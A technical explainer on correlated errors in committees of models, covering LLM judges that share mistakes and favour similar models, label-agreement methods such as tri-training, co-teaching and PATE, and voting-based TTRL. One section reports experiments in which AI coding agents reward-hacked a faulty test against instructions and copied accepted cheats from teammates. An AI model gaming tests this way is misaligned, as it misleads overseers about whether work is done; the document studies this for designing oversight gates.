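*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows that programmers who haven't copied one another or learned from the same textbook can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. The paper compares this to tossing two similar coins that don't affect each other. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25 because they are tossed under the same condition.

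For software, let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on input $x$. Two programs picked at random both fail with probability

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the probability that both models would fail if their failures were independent, and the second is the variance of the difficulty across inputs. This variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

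Uneven difficulty can have a large effect even when no input is very hard. In one hypothetical example, 99 percent of inputs never cause a failure, and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of programs to fail. The average program fails once in 5,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Because difficulty is uneven, reaching that rate takes 17 programs.

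The same reasoning applies to a gate if $\theta(x)$ is the proportion of available models that would approve a bad update $x$. If a developer draws $n$ models at random and requires all of them to approve, the false acceptance rate is $E[\theta^n]$. As the committee grows, this rate falls towards the share of bad updates that fool every available model. If only a fixed fraction of the committee must approve, a large committee accepts nearly every bad update that fools more than that fraction of the available models. Raising the required fraction reduces the number of such updates, but adding members does not.

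### Wrong answers that language models share

Language models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. Among the 71 models, when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the wrong options. Among the 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random picking. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more often than if they picked at random.

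Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on more of their mistakes, but typically by only 2 to 8 percentage points. The more accurate two models were, the more often their remaining mistakes coincided, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Replacing a weak model in the group with a strong one therefore reduces the number of mistakes, but the other models are less likely to catch the ones that remain. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

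When a model judges an answer by comparing it with its own, it approves any mistake that it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, often by more when the two came from the same company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges favour similar models in general. Their measure of similarity starts from how often two models agree, then corrects for the agreement expected of independent models with the same accuracy:

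$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

The measure is 0 for independent models and rises towards 1 as their answers and mistakes coincide. All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model to be right 67 percent of the time. But the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51 percent to the small Qwen model's 41 percent. The members of a gate should therefore differ from the model that proposes the updates, as well as from one another.

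### Counting effective votes

For an ordinary approve-or-reject decision, what matters is whether members err on the same cases. The usual measure is the correlation $\varphi$ between two members' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. If $n$ votes each have variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between pairs is $\varphi$, the variance of their mean is

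$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)\varphi].$$

The mean of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent votes would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\varphi}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* calculates the effective number of independent votes for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At this correlation, five models are equivalent to 1.95 votes, and no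 number of models can be equivalent to more than about 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1 percent. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been wrong on about one unanimous verdict in 5,000. Overall, the majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. The predicted accuracy for independent judges was 94.0 percent. On two similar data sets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

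More complex ways of counting the votes hardly helped. One method weighted each judge by its accuracy, and another, Dawid–Skene, estimated each judge's error rates from the votes alone. Across four data sets, neither closed more than 11 percent of the gap between the actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A third method chose weights to cancel correlated errors. It closed 21 percent of the gap on one data set but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

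The models' shared errors evidently don't come only from items that people also find hard. Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the effective number of votes rose only to 2.67. In a separate test with more clear-cut answers, where the judges chose the better of two chatbot responses, it was 1.99. Human disagreement explained only 7 to 14 percent of the gap on the main data set.

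Two groups of models can have the same effective number of votes but unanimously accept bad updates at very different rates. In the example where 5 percent of bad updates fool every member, the correlation between two members' approvals of bad updates is 0.21, so nine members are worth about 3.4 votes, and they unanimously accept 5 percent of bad updates. If the same correlation came from difficulty that varied smoothly across bad updates (following a beta distribution), they would unanimously accept only about 0.3 percent.

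A developer can measure the unanimous error rate directly by submitting updates that are known to be bad. Out of 300 such updates, three members would unanimously approve two or three if their errors were independent, but about 16 if 5 percent of the updates were of a kind that all three miss. This works only if the planted updates resemble the bad updates the gate will receive in use.

### When members see one another's votes

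The nine judges answered separately, so their agreement came from the models themselves. Models that can see earlier votes may also copy them. Suppose model A votes first, and models B and C each copy A's vote half the time and otherwise judge for themselves. Each of the three still approves 20 percent of bad updates. But when A approves one, B and C each approve it with probability 0.6, so all three approve 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 7.2 percent, of bad updates. If they voted independently, all three would approve only 0.8 percent.

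Experiments suggest that AI agents can strongly influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code specially to pass a test and required agents to report any task they could not complete. Agents working alone cheated this way 7 percent of the time. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

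Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed only its label. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who saw the rejected cheats cheated anyway. Agents seem to have taken the accepted label as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. But they could also see code in the cheat that passed the faulty test, which could explain why rejected cheats spread too. A gate that leaves rejected updates where other agents can read them may therefore spread the method it blocked.

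Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and the effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. The agents were writing code, not voting on updates, so the percentages can't be applied to a committee.

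Evidence from real use is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which misbehaviour seems to have spread between agents through a message board. But the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is hard to tell how much they influenced one another. Vaid avoided this problem by choosing which agents saw a cheat.

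A secret ballot, in which each model votes before it sees any other vote, prevents copying but not mistakes that the models already share. The nine judges answered separately and still had only 2.18 effective votes.

Secrecy also prevents members from warning each other. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater in the record led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings were less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent copied an accepted one. A committee could collect secret votes first and then circulate any objections before the update takes effect. Vaid's results favour that order, although they don't test it on voting.

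### Choosing members that differ

Using models from several developers helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems, then combined the programs by majority vote. Groups of three programs achieved 43 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and groups of five achieved 44 percent. Groups written entirely by one model achieved less than 30 percent. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt.

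Whether models come from different companies is a poor guide to whether they make different mistakes. Among the nine judges, the average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies, were the most correlated pair, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation. Measuring which mistakes the judges share would be a better way to choose them.

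In theory, a member that works in a different way could help much more. Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* and showed that using different development methods lowers the chance that several programs fail together. If two methods have difficulties $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, a program from each fails on the same input with probability

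$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

The covariance replaces the variance in the earlier formula. It can be zero and, unlike a variance, it can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other.

In the earlier example, three members with a 5 percent common error unanimously accept 5.4 percent of bad updates. Two of them together accept 7.4 percent. If a developer replaces the third with a check that also accepts 20 percent of bad updates but errs independently of the other two, the rate falls to 0.2 × 7.4, or about 1.5 percent. Adding more members like the original three would never bring it below 5 percent.

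Such a check might run the proposed code on hidden tests, or look up a claim in a source that the other members have not seen. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before a system labels work as accepted, but did not measure how well they work. Different inputs alone are not enough, since voting among the council-meeting classifiers brought only a small gain. There is also little direct evidence on whether different training data helps, because the language model studies described here compared existing models instead of training new ones on deliberately different data.

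A developer also cannot assume that a new kind of model in the group will err independently of the others. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence when failures must be extremely rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a million cases, a tester would need about three million trials without a joint failure. A gate that checks training labels might process that many cases, but a gate that checks new versions of a model never will.

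### Weighing correlated votes

If the members can't be made independent, the system can at least count their votes in a way that allows for the dependence. A majority vote treats two models that nearly always agree as two separate pieces of evidence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, replace it with a model from the physics of magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. Let $J_j$ be 1 if judge $j$ votes yes and 0 if it votes no, and let $y$ be the true answer. The probability of a set of votes is proportional to

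$$\exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} J_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} J_j J_k\Big).$$

The number $h_j$ describes how readily judge $j$ votes yes, and $W_{jk}$ describes how strongly judges $j$ and $k$ tend to vote yes together. If $W$ is the same whatever the true answer, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the correlations. If $W$ depends on the true answer, the best rule also depends on which pairs of judges voted yes.

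Two theorems show that ignoring the dependence between judges can cause errors that adding more judges does not remove. In the simplest case, each judge votes yes half the time whatever the true answer is, so a single vote carries no information. When the true answer is yes, most judges tend to vote the same way, either for or against, and when it is no, the votes split roughly evenly. A rule that assumes independence can't use these votes to find the answer, however many judges there are, but a rule that measures how lopsided the vote is, in either direction, becomes almost always right as the number of judges grows. The second theorem covers judges who are each better than chance. The rule that assumes independence still gets a fixed share of answers wrong, because the judges sometimes make the same mistake together.

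The method also beat a weighted majority vote on real data. With six language models as judges, it was right 90 percent of the time about whether a passage answered a question (82 percent for the vote), 79 percent about whether a comment was toxic (72 percent), and 68 percent about whether a summary was correct (61 percent). The method learned its parameters from 1,000 to 3,000 items without using the correct answers.

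These gains are much larger than those in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which concluded that no weighting scheme could make up for the judges' lack of independence. The two studies used different tasks and judges, and the earlier tests did not include an Ising model. The comparison by Balasubramanian and colleagues is also with other voting rules, not with the best single judge, which was often the hardest to beat in the nine-judge study.

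Even a perfect model of how the members' errors are correlated can't distinguish a good update from a bad one that receives the same votes, but it can correctly estimate the risk that an approved update is bad. If a tenth of proposals are bad and each of three members approves 95 percent of good ones, a developer who assumes independence will expect about one in 1,000 unanimously approved updates to be bad. With the 5 percent common error, the true figure is about one in 145, which may be high enough to justify having a person review some of the unanimously approved updates.

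## Accepting a training label only when classifiers agree

A company may hold a million emails of which people have labelled only a few hundred. Classifiers trained on those few hundred can propose labels for the rest, and a committee can decide which proposals to learn from. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Train several classifiers on the labelled emails.
2. Have each classifier predict a label for an unlabelled email.
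3. If enough predictions match, add the email to the training data with that label. This is a pseudo-label, because no person or other reliable source has checked it. If too few match, leave the email unlabelled.
4. Retrain the classifiers on the enlarged data and return to step 2.

Later rounds can accept emails that earlier rounds left out, because the retrained classifiers agree on more of them. But wrong pseudo-labels also enter the training data and make the classifiers more likely to agree on similar mistakes in the next round.

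Suppose two classifiers each sort 80 percent of emails correctly into phishing and genuine. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68 percent of the emails and are both wrong on about 5.9 percent of those. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average among the nine language-model judges described earlier, they agree on 80 percent and are both wrong on about 12.7 percent of those. The correlated pair labels more emails, so it looks more useful, but its labels are wrong about twice as often.

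### Two views of the same page

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, sought independence between classifiers by giving them different data about the same web pages. The task was to recognize the home pages of university courses. One classifier saw only the words on a page, and the other saw only the words in links pointing to it. Blum and Mitchell call each set of words a "view" of the page, and assume that either view would be enough to classify it, given enough labelled examples.

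The main theorem in "Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training" assumes conditional independence. Among course pages, the words on a page must be independent of the words in the links to it, and the same must hold among all other pages. One classifier's mistakes are then random with respect to the words the other classifier uses, so a learner can average them out.

For example, suppose that 22 percent of pages are course pages, and that a crude rule labels any page containing the word "handouts" as a course page. The rule picks out 10 percent of all pages, and half of those are course pages, so it finds only 23 percent of the course pages and mislabels 6 percent of the others. The link classifier can still learn from these poor labels if the views are independent, because the rule then picks out 23 percent of course pages and 6 percent of other pages whatever their links contain.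 With enough unlabelled pages, the classifier can learn which link words go with the higher rate.

Blum and Mitchell prove that this works for any kind of classifier that can learn despite random label errors. The starting rule only has to be somewhat better than chance, and no more labelled pages are needed. The argument fails if the mistakes follow a pattern in the second view. For example, if "handouts" also appears on workshop pages, and links to those pages contain "workshop", the link classifier will learn that "workshop" indicates a course. Blum and Mitchell remark that the theorem is so strong that full independence seems implausible.

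The test used 12 labelled pages and 776 unlabelled ones. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labelled the four pages it was most confident about, one as a course page and three as other pages, and both then trained on the enlarged set. The error rate of the two classifiers combined fell from 11.1 to 5.0 percent, averaged over five random splits of one data set. The page classifier's error rate fell from 12.9 to 6.2 percent, but the link classifier's fell only from 12.4 to 11.6 percent, perhaps because links contain so few words.

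In co-training, each classifier adds its most confident labels to the shared training data, even if the other classifier would reject them. Platanios (2018) points out in *Agreement-based Learning* that one confidently wrong model can therefore corrupt the training data for the others.

### Two classifiers teach the third

In *Tri-training*, Zhou and Li (2005) train three classifiers on different random samples of the labelled examples, so the method doesn't need two views of the data. Each classifier then learns from an unlabelled example only if the other two agree on its label, and it uses the label they agreed on. After training, the three classify new examples by majority vote.

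Agreement alone is not enough for acceptance. Let $|L_t|$ be the number of pseudo-labels that a pair wants to pass on in round $t$, and $e_t$ the estimated share of them that are wrong. The third classifier retrains only if

$$|L_t| > |L_{t-1}| \quad\text{and}\quad e_t\,|L_t| < e_{t-1}\,|L_{t-1}|.$$

Each round must therefore produce more labels than the previous one, with fewer expected mistakes among them. This condition comes from the theory of learning with random label errors, in which $m$ examples with a share $\eta$ of wrong labels are about as useful as $m(1-2\eta)^2$ correctly labeled ones.

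Suppose there are 100 correctly labelled examples, and in the first round a pair of classifiers passes on 200 pseudo-labels, of which 10 percent, or 20, are wrong. The combined 300 examples are worth about 225 correct ones. In the second round, the pair agrees on 400 examples with an error rate of 6 percent, which would mean 24 mistakes. The algorithm therefore keeps a random 333 of the 400, bringing the expected number of mistakes just below 20. The training set is then worth about 357 correct examples. Because the second batch replaces the first, a wrong label from round one does not necessarily carry over into round two.

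The algorithm estimates $e_t$ by counting how often the pair is wrong on the labelled examples where it agrees. This measures shared errors directly, without assuming that the classifiers' errors are independent. However, the classifiers have already learned from those examples, so the estimate is probably too low. Also, 100 examples are too few to reliably distinguish a 3 percent error rate from 6 percent. *A new semi-supervised inductive transfer learning framework* (2021) reuses tri-training's conditions in a method that also learns from data on a related task.

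### Learning only from disagreement

A committee can also screen labels that already exist. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2017), in *Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"*, wanted to train a network to tell men from women in photographs. They had the people's names but not their gender, so they used an online service that guesses gender from a name. Names that both men and women use produced wrong labels.

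Wrong labels do more damage late in training. Suppose 20 percent of the labels are wrong, and a classifier updates only when its prediction differs from the label. When the classifier is right half the time, 20 percent of its updates come from wrong labels. Once it is right 95 percent of the time, it has few mistakes left to correct, so 83 percent of its updates come from wrong labels.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz train two networks with different random starting weights, and update both only on examples where their predictions differ. The label still determines the direction of the update but no longer affects whether an update happens. If a random 20 percent of the labels are wrong, wrong labels account for 20 percent of the updates throughout training. When the networks agree and are right, training on the example would improve them little. Updates become rarer as the networks improve. Query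 by committee uses disagreement in a similar way.

For a simple linear classifier and labels flipped at random with probability $\mu$, the expected number of updates has a proven upper limit. This limit is proportional to $1/(1-2\mu)^2$, so it is 25 times higher when 40 percent of labels are wrong than when none are.

However, the networks can stop changing before they are accurate. Two identical networks never disagree, so they never learn. Even on some data sets with no wrong labels, two classifiers with random starting weights end up wrong at least an eighth of the time. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz recommend starting with ordinary training and switching to the disagreement rule later. On the photographs, their method beat the alternatives they tried.

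### Filtering the labels as well

Disagreement selects examples that may be useful, but it doesn't check their labels. *Co-teaching* (2018) adds a check based on the loss, which measures how far a network's prediction is from the label. Networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize individual wrong labels, so an example with a small loss probably has a correct label. Each of two networks picks the small-loss examples from a batch for the other to train on. If half the labels are thought to be wrong, the share of each batch that a network keeps falls from all to half over the first ten passes through the data.

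Each network thus learns only from examples the other selects, because a network that selected its own would keep reinforcing what it had already learned. But Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, observed that the two networks gradually become alike, which removes the benefit of the exchange. Their method, co-teaching+, first discards the examples on which the networks agree, then exchanges small-loss examples from the rest.

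Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Combating Noisy Labels by Agreement*, did the opposite. In their method, JoCoR, the loss for an example $x$ with label $y$ is

$$\ell(x) = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{label}}(x,y) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{agree}}(x).$$

The first term of the joint loss measures how far the two networks' predictions are from the label, and the second measures how far they are from each other. An example has a small joint loss only if the networks agree with the label and with each other. Both networks then train on the small-loss examples, which also makes their predictions more alike.

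Wei and colleagues tested all these methods with the same network design. The table gives the accuracy on correctly labelled test images from two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). In the CIFAR-10 test, half the training labels were randomly wrong. In the CIFAR-100 test, half the classes had errors, with 40 percent of their training labels naming a similar class instead.

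| Method | Examples used for training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | All | 42.7% | 27.3% |
| Update by disagreement | Networks disagree | 40.2% | 26.1% |
| Co-teaching | Small loss for the other network | 71.3% | 28.4% |
| Co-teaching+ | Networks disagree, and small loss for the other network | 57.1% | 33.6% |
| JoCoR | Small joint loss | 79.4% | 32.7% |

Selecting examples by disagreement alone did slightly worse than ordinary training, because many of the disputed examples have wrong labels. Co-teaching+ did much worse than co-teaching on CIFAR-10 but better on CIFAR-100. Wei and colleagues explain that few examples pass both of co-teaching+'s filters when many labels are wrong. With a hundred classes, the networks probably disagree more often, so more examples remain and keeping the networks different helps. The ranking also depends on the network, since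 co-teaching+ beat co-teaching on CIFAR-10 when Yu and colleagues used a smaller one.

JoCoR penalizes disagreement between two networks, although a committee usually benefits from members that differ. The penalty probably works because the networks learn real patterns in much the same way but memorize random errors differently, so it mainly discourages memorizing. It should help less when the errors follow a pattern that both networks can learn, and the results are consistent with this. With 20 percent of CIFAR-10 labels wrong at random, JoCoR raised accuracy from 69.2 to 85.7 percent. With the same overall share wrong, but with errors only between similar classes, it raised accuracy from 69.4 to 76.4 percent.

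The gain was also smaller when the researchers had not introduced the label errors themselves. On Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels, JoCoR ended at 69.8 percent accuracy, compared with 64.7 for ordinary training and 58.8 for co-teaching+. In the tests with artificial errors, the researchers gave the small-loss selection methods the share of labels that were wrong. A developer would normally have to estimate this share, for instance from a sample of checked labels.

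### Agreement that protects privacy

Agreement can also protect the privacy of the people whose records the classifiers learned from. In 2017 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which divides private data, such as medical records, among many "teacher" models so that no two teachers share a record. The teachers vote on labels for public, unlabelled examples, and a "student" model, the only one published, learns from the labelled examples.

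Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, added an acceptance threshold. If $n_j$ teachers vote for label $j$, the system proceeds as follows:

1. Find the largest vote count, and add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_1$.
2. If the result is below the threshold $T$, release no label. The student does without this example.
3. Otherwise, add fresh noise with a smaller standard deviation $\sigma_2$ to every count, and release the label with the highest total.

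The noise hides the influence of any one record. Since each record reaches only one teacher, removing it can change at most one vote. (This also limits the damage that an attacker can do by planting false records.) Suppose 250 teachers choose between two labels, with $\sigma_2 = 40$. The noise makes the less popular label win with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{erfc}\!\left(\frac{n_1-n_2}{2\sigma_2}\right),$$

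where erfc is the complementary error function, which falls very quickly towards zero as the margin grows. If the vote is 130 to 120, this probability is 43.0 percent, and one teacher changing sides raises it to 44.4 percent. If the vote is 230 to 20, it is about 0.01 percent, and one changed vote raises it by less than 0.002 percentage points. A label from a one-sided vote therefore reveals almost nothing about any single record. It is also more likely to be correct, so the same threshold removes many of the labels that are worst for privacy and worst for training.

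The formal guarantee is called differential privacy. For any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results, the training procedure $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for the privacy guarantee to fail. Each query to the teachers adds to the total $\varepsilon$, even if they release no label, because the threshold check also uses the private votes.

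The table compares the 2017 rule, which answered every query, with the 2018 threshold rule. The data sets are MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), Adult (census records) and Glyph (printed characters from 150 classes). The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained directly on the private data.

| Data set | Rule | Labels released | ε | Student's accuracy | Without privacy |
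|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2017 | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Threshold | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | 2017 | 500 | 5.04 | 82.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | Threshold | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Adult | 2017 | 500 | 2.66 | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Adult | Threshold | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Glyph | 2017 | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Threshold | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |

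On the house numbers, the threshold rule released six times as many labels at about the same privacy loss, and the student's accuracy rose by almost nine percentage points. For Glyph, the teachers left more than a thousand of 12,000 queries unanswered. (The paper's text gives an accuracy of 73.5 percent and an $\varepsilon$ of 1.02 for this experiment, but its table gives different figures.) These gains don't come from the threshold alone, because Papernot and colleagues also switched to a kind of noise with fewer extreme values.

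The gate is also much less strict than its threshold suggests. For MNIST, with 250 teachers, a threshold of $T = 200$ and noise of $\sigma_1 = 150$, a unanimous vote passes only 63 percent of the time, and a label with half the votes passes 31 percent of the time. With thousands of teachers, the same amount of noise matters less, so the check can be sharper, but each teacher has less data to learn from.

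Teachers trained on separate data can still make the same errors. If most of them misclassify a smudged 7 as a 1, the wrong label will probably pass the agreement check, and the student will learn it. The privacy guarantee still holds, because it does not depend on whether the label is correct.

In a second version of the threshold rule, the teachers label an example if their votes differ enough from the student's prediction. If the student already agrees with them and is confident, it keeps its own label, and the teachers don't need to hold the second, more revealing vote. This version combines the two approaches to selection by treating agreement among the teachers as a sign that a label is correct and disagreement with the student as a sign that it is worth learning. On Glyph, it reached 73.2 percent accuracy with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.84, while the 2017 rule reached 72.4 percent with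 an $\varepsilon$ of 4.3.

### Consensus without a threshold

Agreement is still a common test for labels when the answer is one of a few categories. The cancer-treatment study *CancerGUIDE* used it in 2025 to build a test set, and developers also train language models on the models' own majority answers. Agreement is harder to require for numerical predictions, because two models rarely give exactly the same number. Tirsgaard, Fredsgaard and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graphs via Ensemble Consensus* by using the average prediction as a training target. In 2018, Platanios had proposed training models towards a consensus.

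Tirsgaard and colleagues train several networks at once. Each learns from labelled molecules and, on unlabelled ones, is also penalised for differing from the group's average prediction. The method uses every unlabelled molecule, even when the predictions are far apart, so it averages predictions rather than requiring agreement. It suits chemistry because, unlike many rival methods, it doesn't need altered copies of an example that keep the same label. A slightly rotated photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but a small change to a molecule can alter its properties completely.

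The mathematical justification is an identity for squared errors. If $M$ models predict $f_1,\dots,f_M$, with average $\bar f$, and the true value is $y$, then

$$(\bar f-y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(f_m-y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(f_m-\bar f)^2.$$

The squared error of the models' average prediction is never larger than the average of their squared errors. If the true value is 10 and two models predict 8 and 14, their squared errors average 10, but their mean prediction has a squared error of only 1. If they predict 13 and 15, their squared errors average 17 and their mean prediction has a squared error of 16, so the averaged target is hardly better than the individual predictions. Consensus training depends on the models making different errors, just as voting does.

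The main test used QM9, a collection of small molecules with 12 calculated properties. The researchers kept the labels of only a tenth of the training molecules and trained groups of four networks. For one property, the internal energy at absolute zero, a single network trained only on the labelled molecules had an average error of 24.9 thousandths of an electronvolt, and averaging the predictions of four such networks reduced it to 20.9. A single network from the consensus group had an error of 20.0, and averaging that group's predictions reduced it to 19.4. On all 12 properties, one network from the consensus group beat the average of four ordinary networks. It also beat a pseudo-labelling method that gives less weight to uncertain labels.

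Neither rival method in this comparison was a committee with an acceptance threshold, so it remains unclear whether leaving out disputed molecules would have worked even better. On other molecular data sets, the researchers reused one penalty strength instead of tuning it each time. The gains there were smaller, and the full group sometimes did no better than an ordinary ensemble.

A training method designed for molecules also helped more than consensus did. It has the network remove artificial noise from the positions of atoms, before or during training. In a test with all the QM9 labels and a separate unlabelled collection, consensus alone reduced a single network's error on one property from 22.4 to 20.8. Using the noise-removal task both before and during training reduced it to 16.9, and adding consensus lowered it to 15.5.

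## Training language models on the answer most votes favour

Developers often teach language models to reason by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. When nobody knows the answers, a pseudo-label can take their place. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had the model vote on the label. They call the method test-time reinforcement learning, because it trains a model on the test questions themselves, without the answers. It works as follows:

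1. Have the model answer a question 64 times. The answers vary because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. Read off the final answer of each sample, and take the most frequent one as the pseudo-label.
3. Give a sample a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label, and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Update the weights, using 32 of the samples, so that the rewarded ones become more likely and the others less likely.
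5. Repeat with the updated model, so that later votes reflect what it has learned.

The votes usually come from a single model. The three classifiers in tri-training at least learned from different samples of the data, but here all 64 votes come from the same weights, so voting can't remove a mistake that the model makes most of the time. With no acceptance threshold, the most frequent answer also becomes the label even if it has only a sixth of the votes.

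### When a wrong answer wins 7 to 5

Suppose the right answer to a question is 12. Out of 16 samples, seven give 18, five give 12, and the other four each give a different wrong answer, so the pseudo-label is 18.

Zuo and colleagues use a common training algorithm, GRPO, which compares each sample's reward $r_i$ with the average for the same question and divides by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}.$$

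The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update changes each sample's probability. A positive advantage makes the sample more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

| Final answer | Samples | Push with the voted label | Push with the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (wrong) | 7 | +1.13 | −0.67 |
| 12 (right) | 5 | −0.88 | +1.48 |
| Other wrong answers | 4 | −0.88 | −0.67 |

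The update therefore strengthens the reasoning that led to 18 and weakens the reasoning that led to 12. If nothing else changes, 18 will probably win the next vote by a larger margin. Once all 16 sampled answers are 18, every reward equals the average, so this question no longer changes the model. Only updates from other questions can then correct the mistake.

In this example, only four of the 16 rewards match those the true answer would have given. Zuo and colleagues argue that rewards are usually much more accurate than labels. If the wrong answers are scattered, most wrong samples don't match the wrong label either, so they correctly receive 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". At the start of training on one set of competition problems, the voted label was right 37 percent of the time, but 92 percent of the rewards were right.

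That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it counts every sample equally and the update does not. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that if a fraction $f$ of the samples match the label, each of them receives a push of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, which grows as $f$ shrinks. Suppose 18 had won with only three votes, one sample had been right, and the other 12 had each given a different wrong answer. Then 12 of the 16 rewards would be correct, but all of the upward push would still go to a wrong answer. Each of the three winning samples would receive a push of 2.08, for a total of 6.2, compared with 7.9 for the seven winning samples in the original example.

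### How much models gain

The method nevertheless works well in many cases. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, on the problems from AIME 2024, an American high-school competition. Its accuracy rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. Accuracy also rose from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

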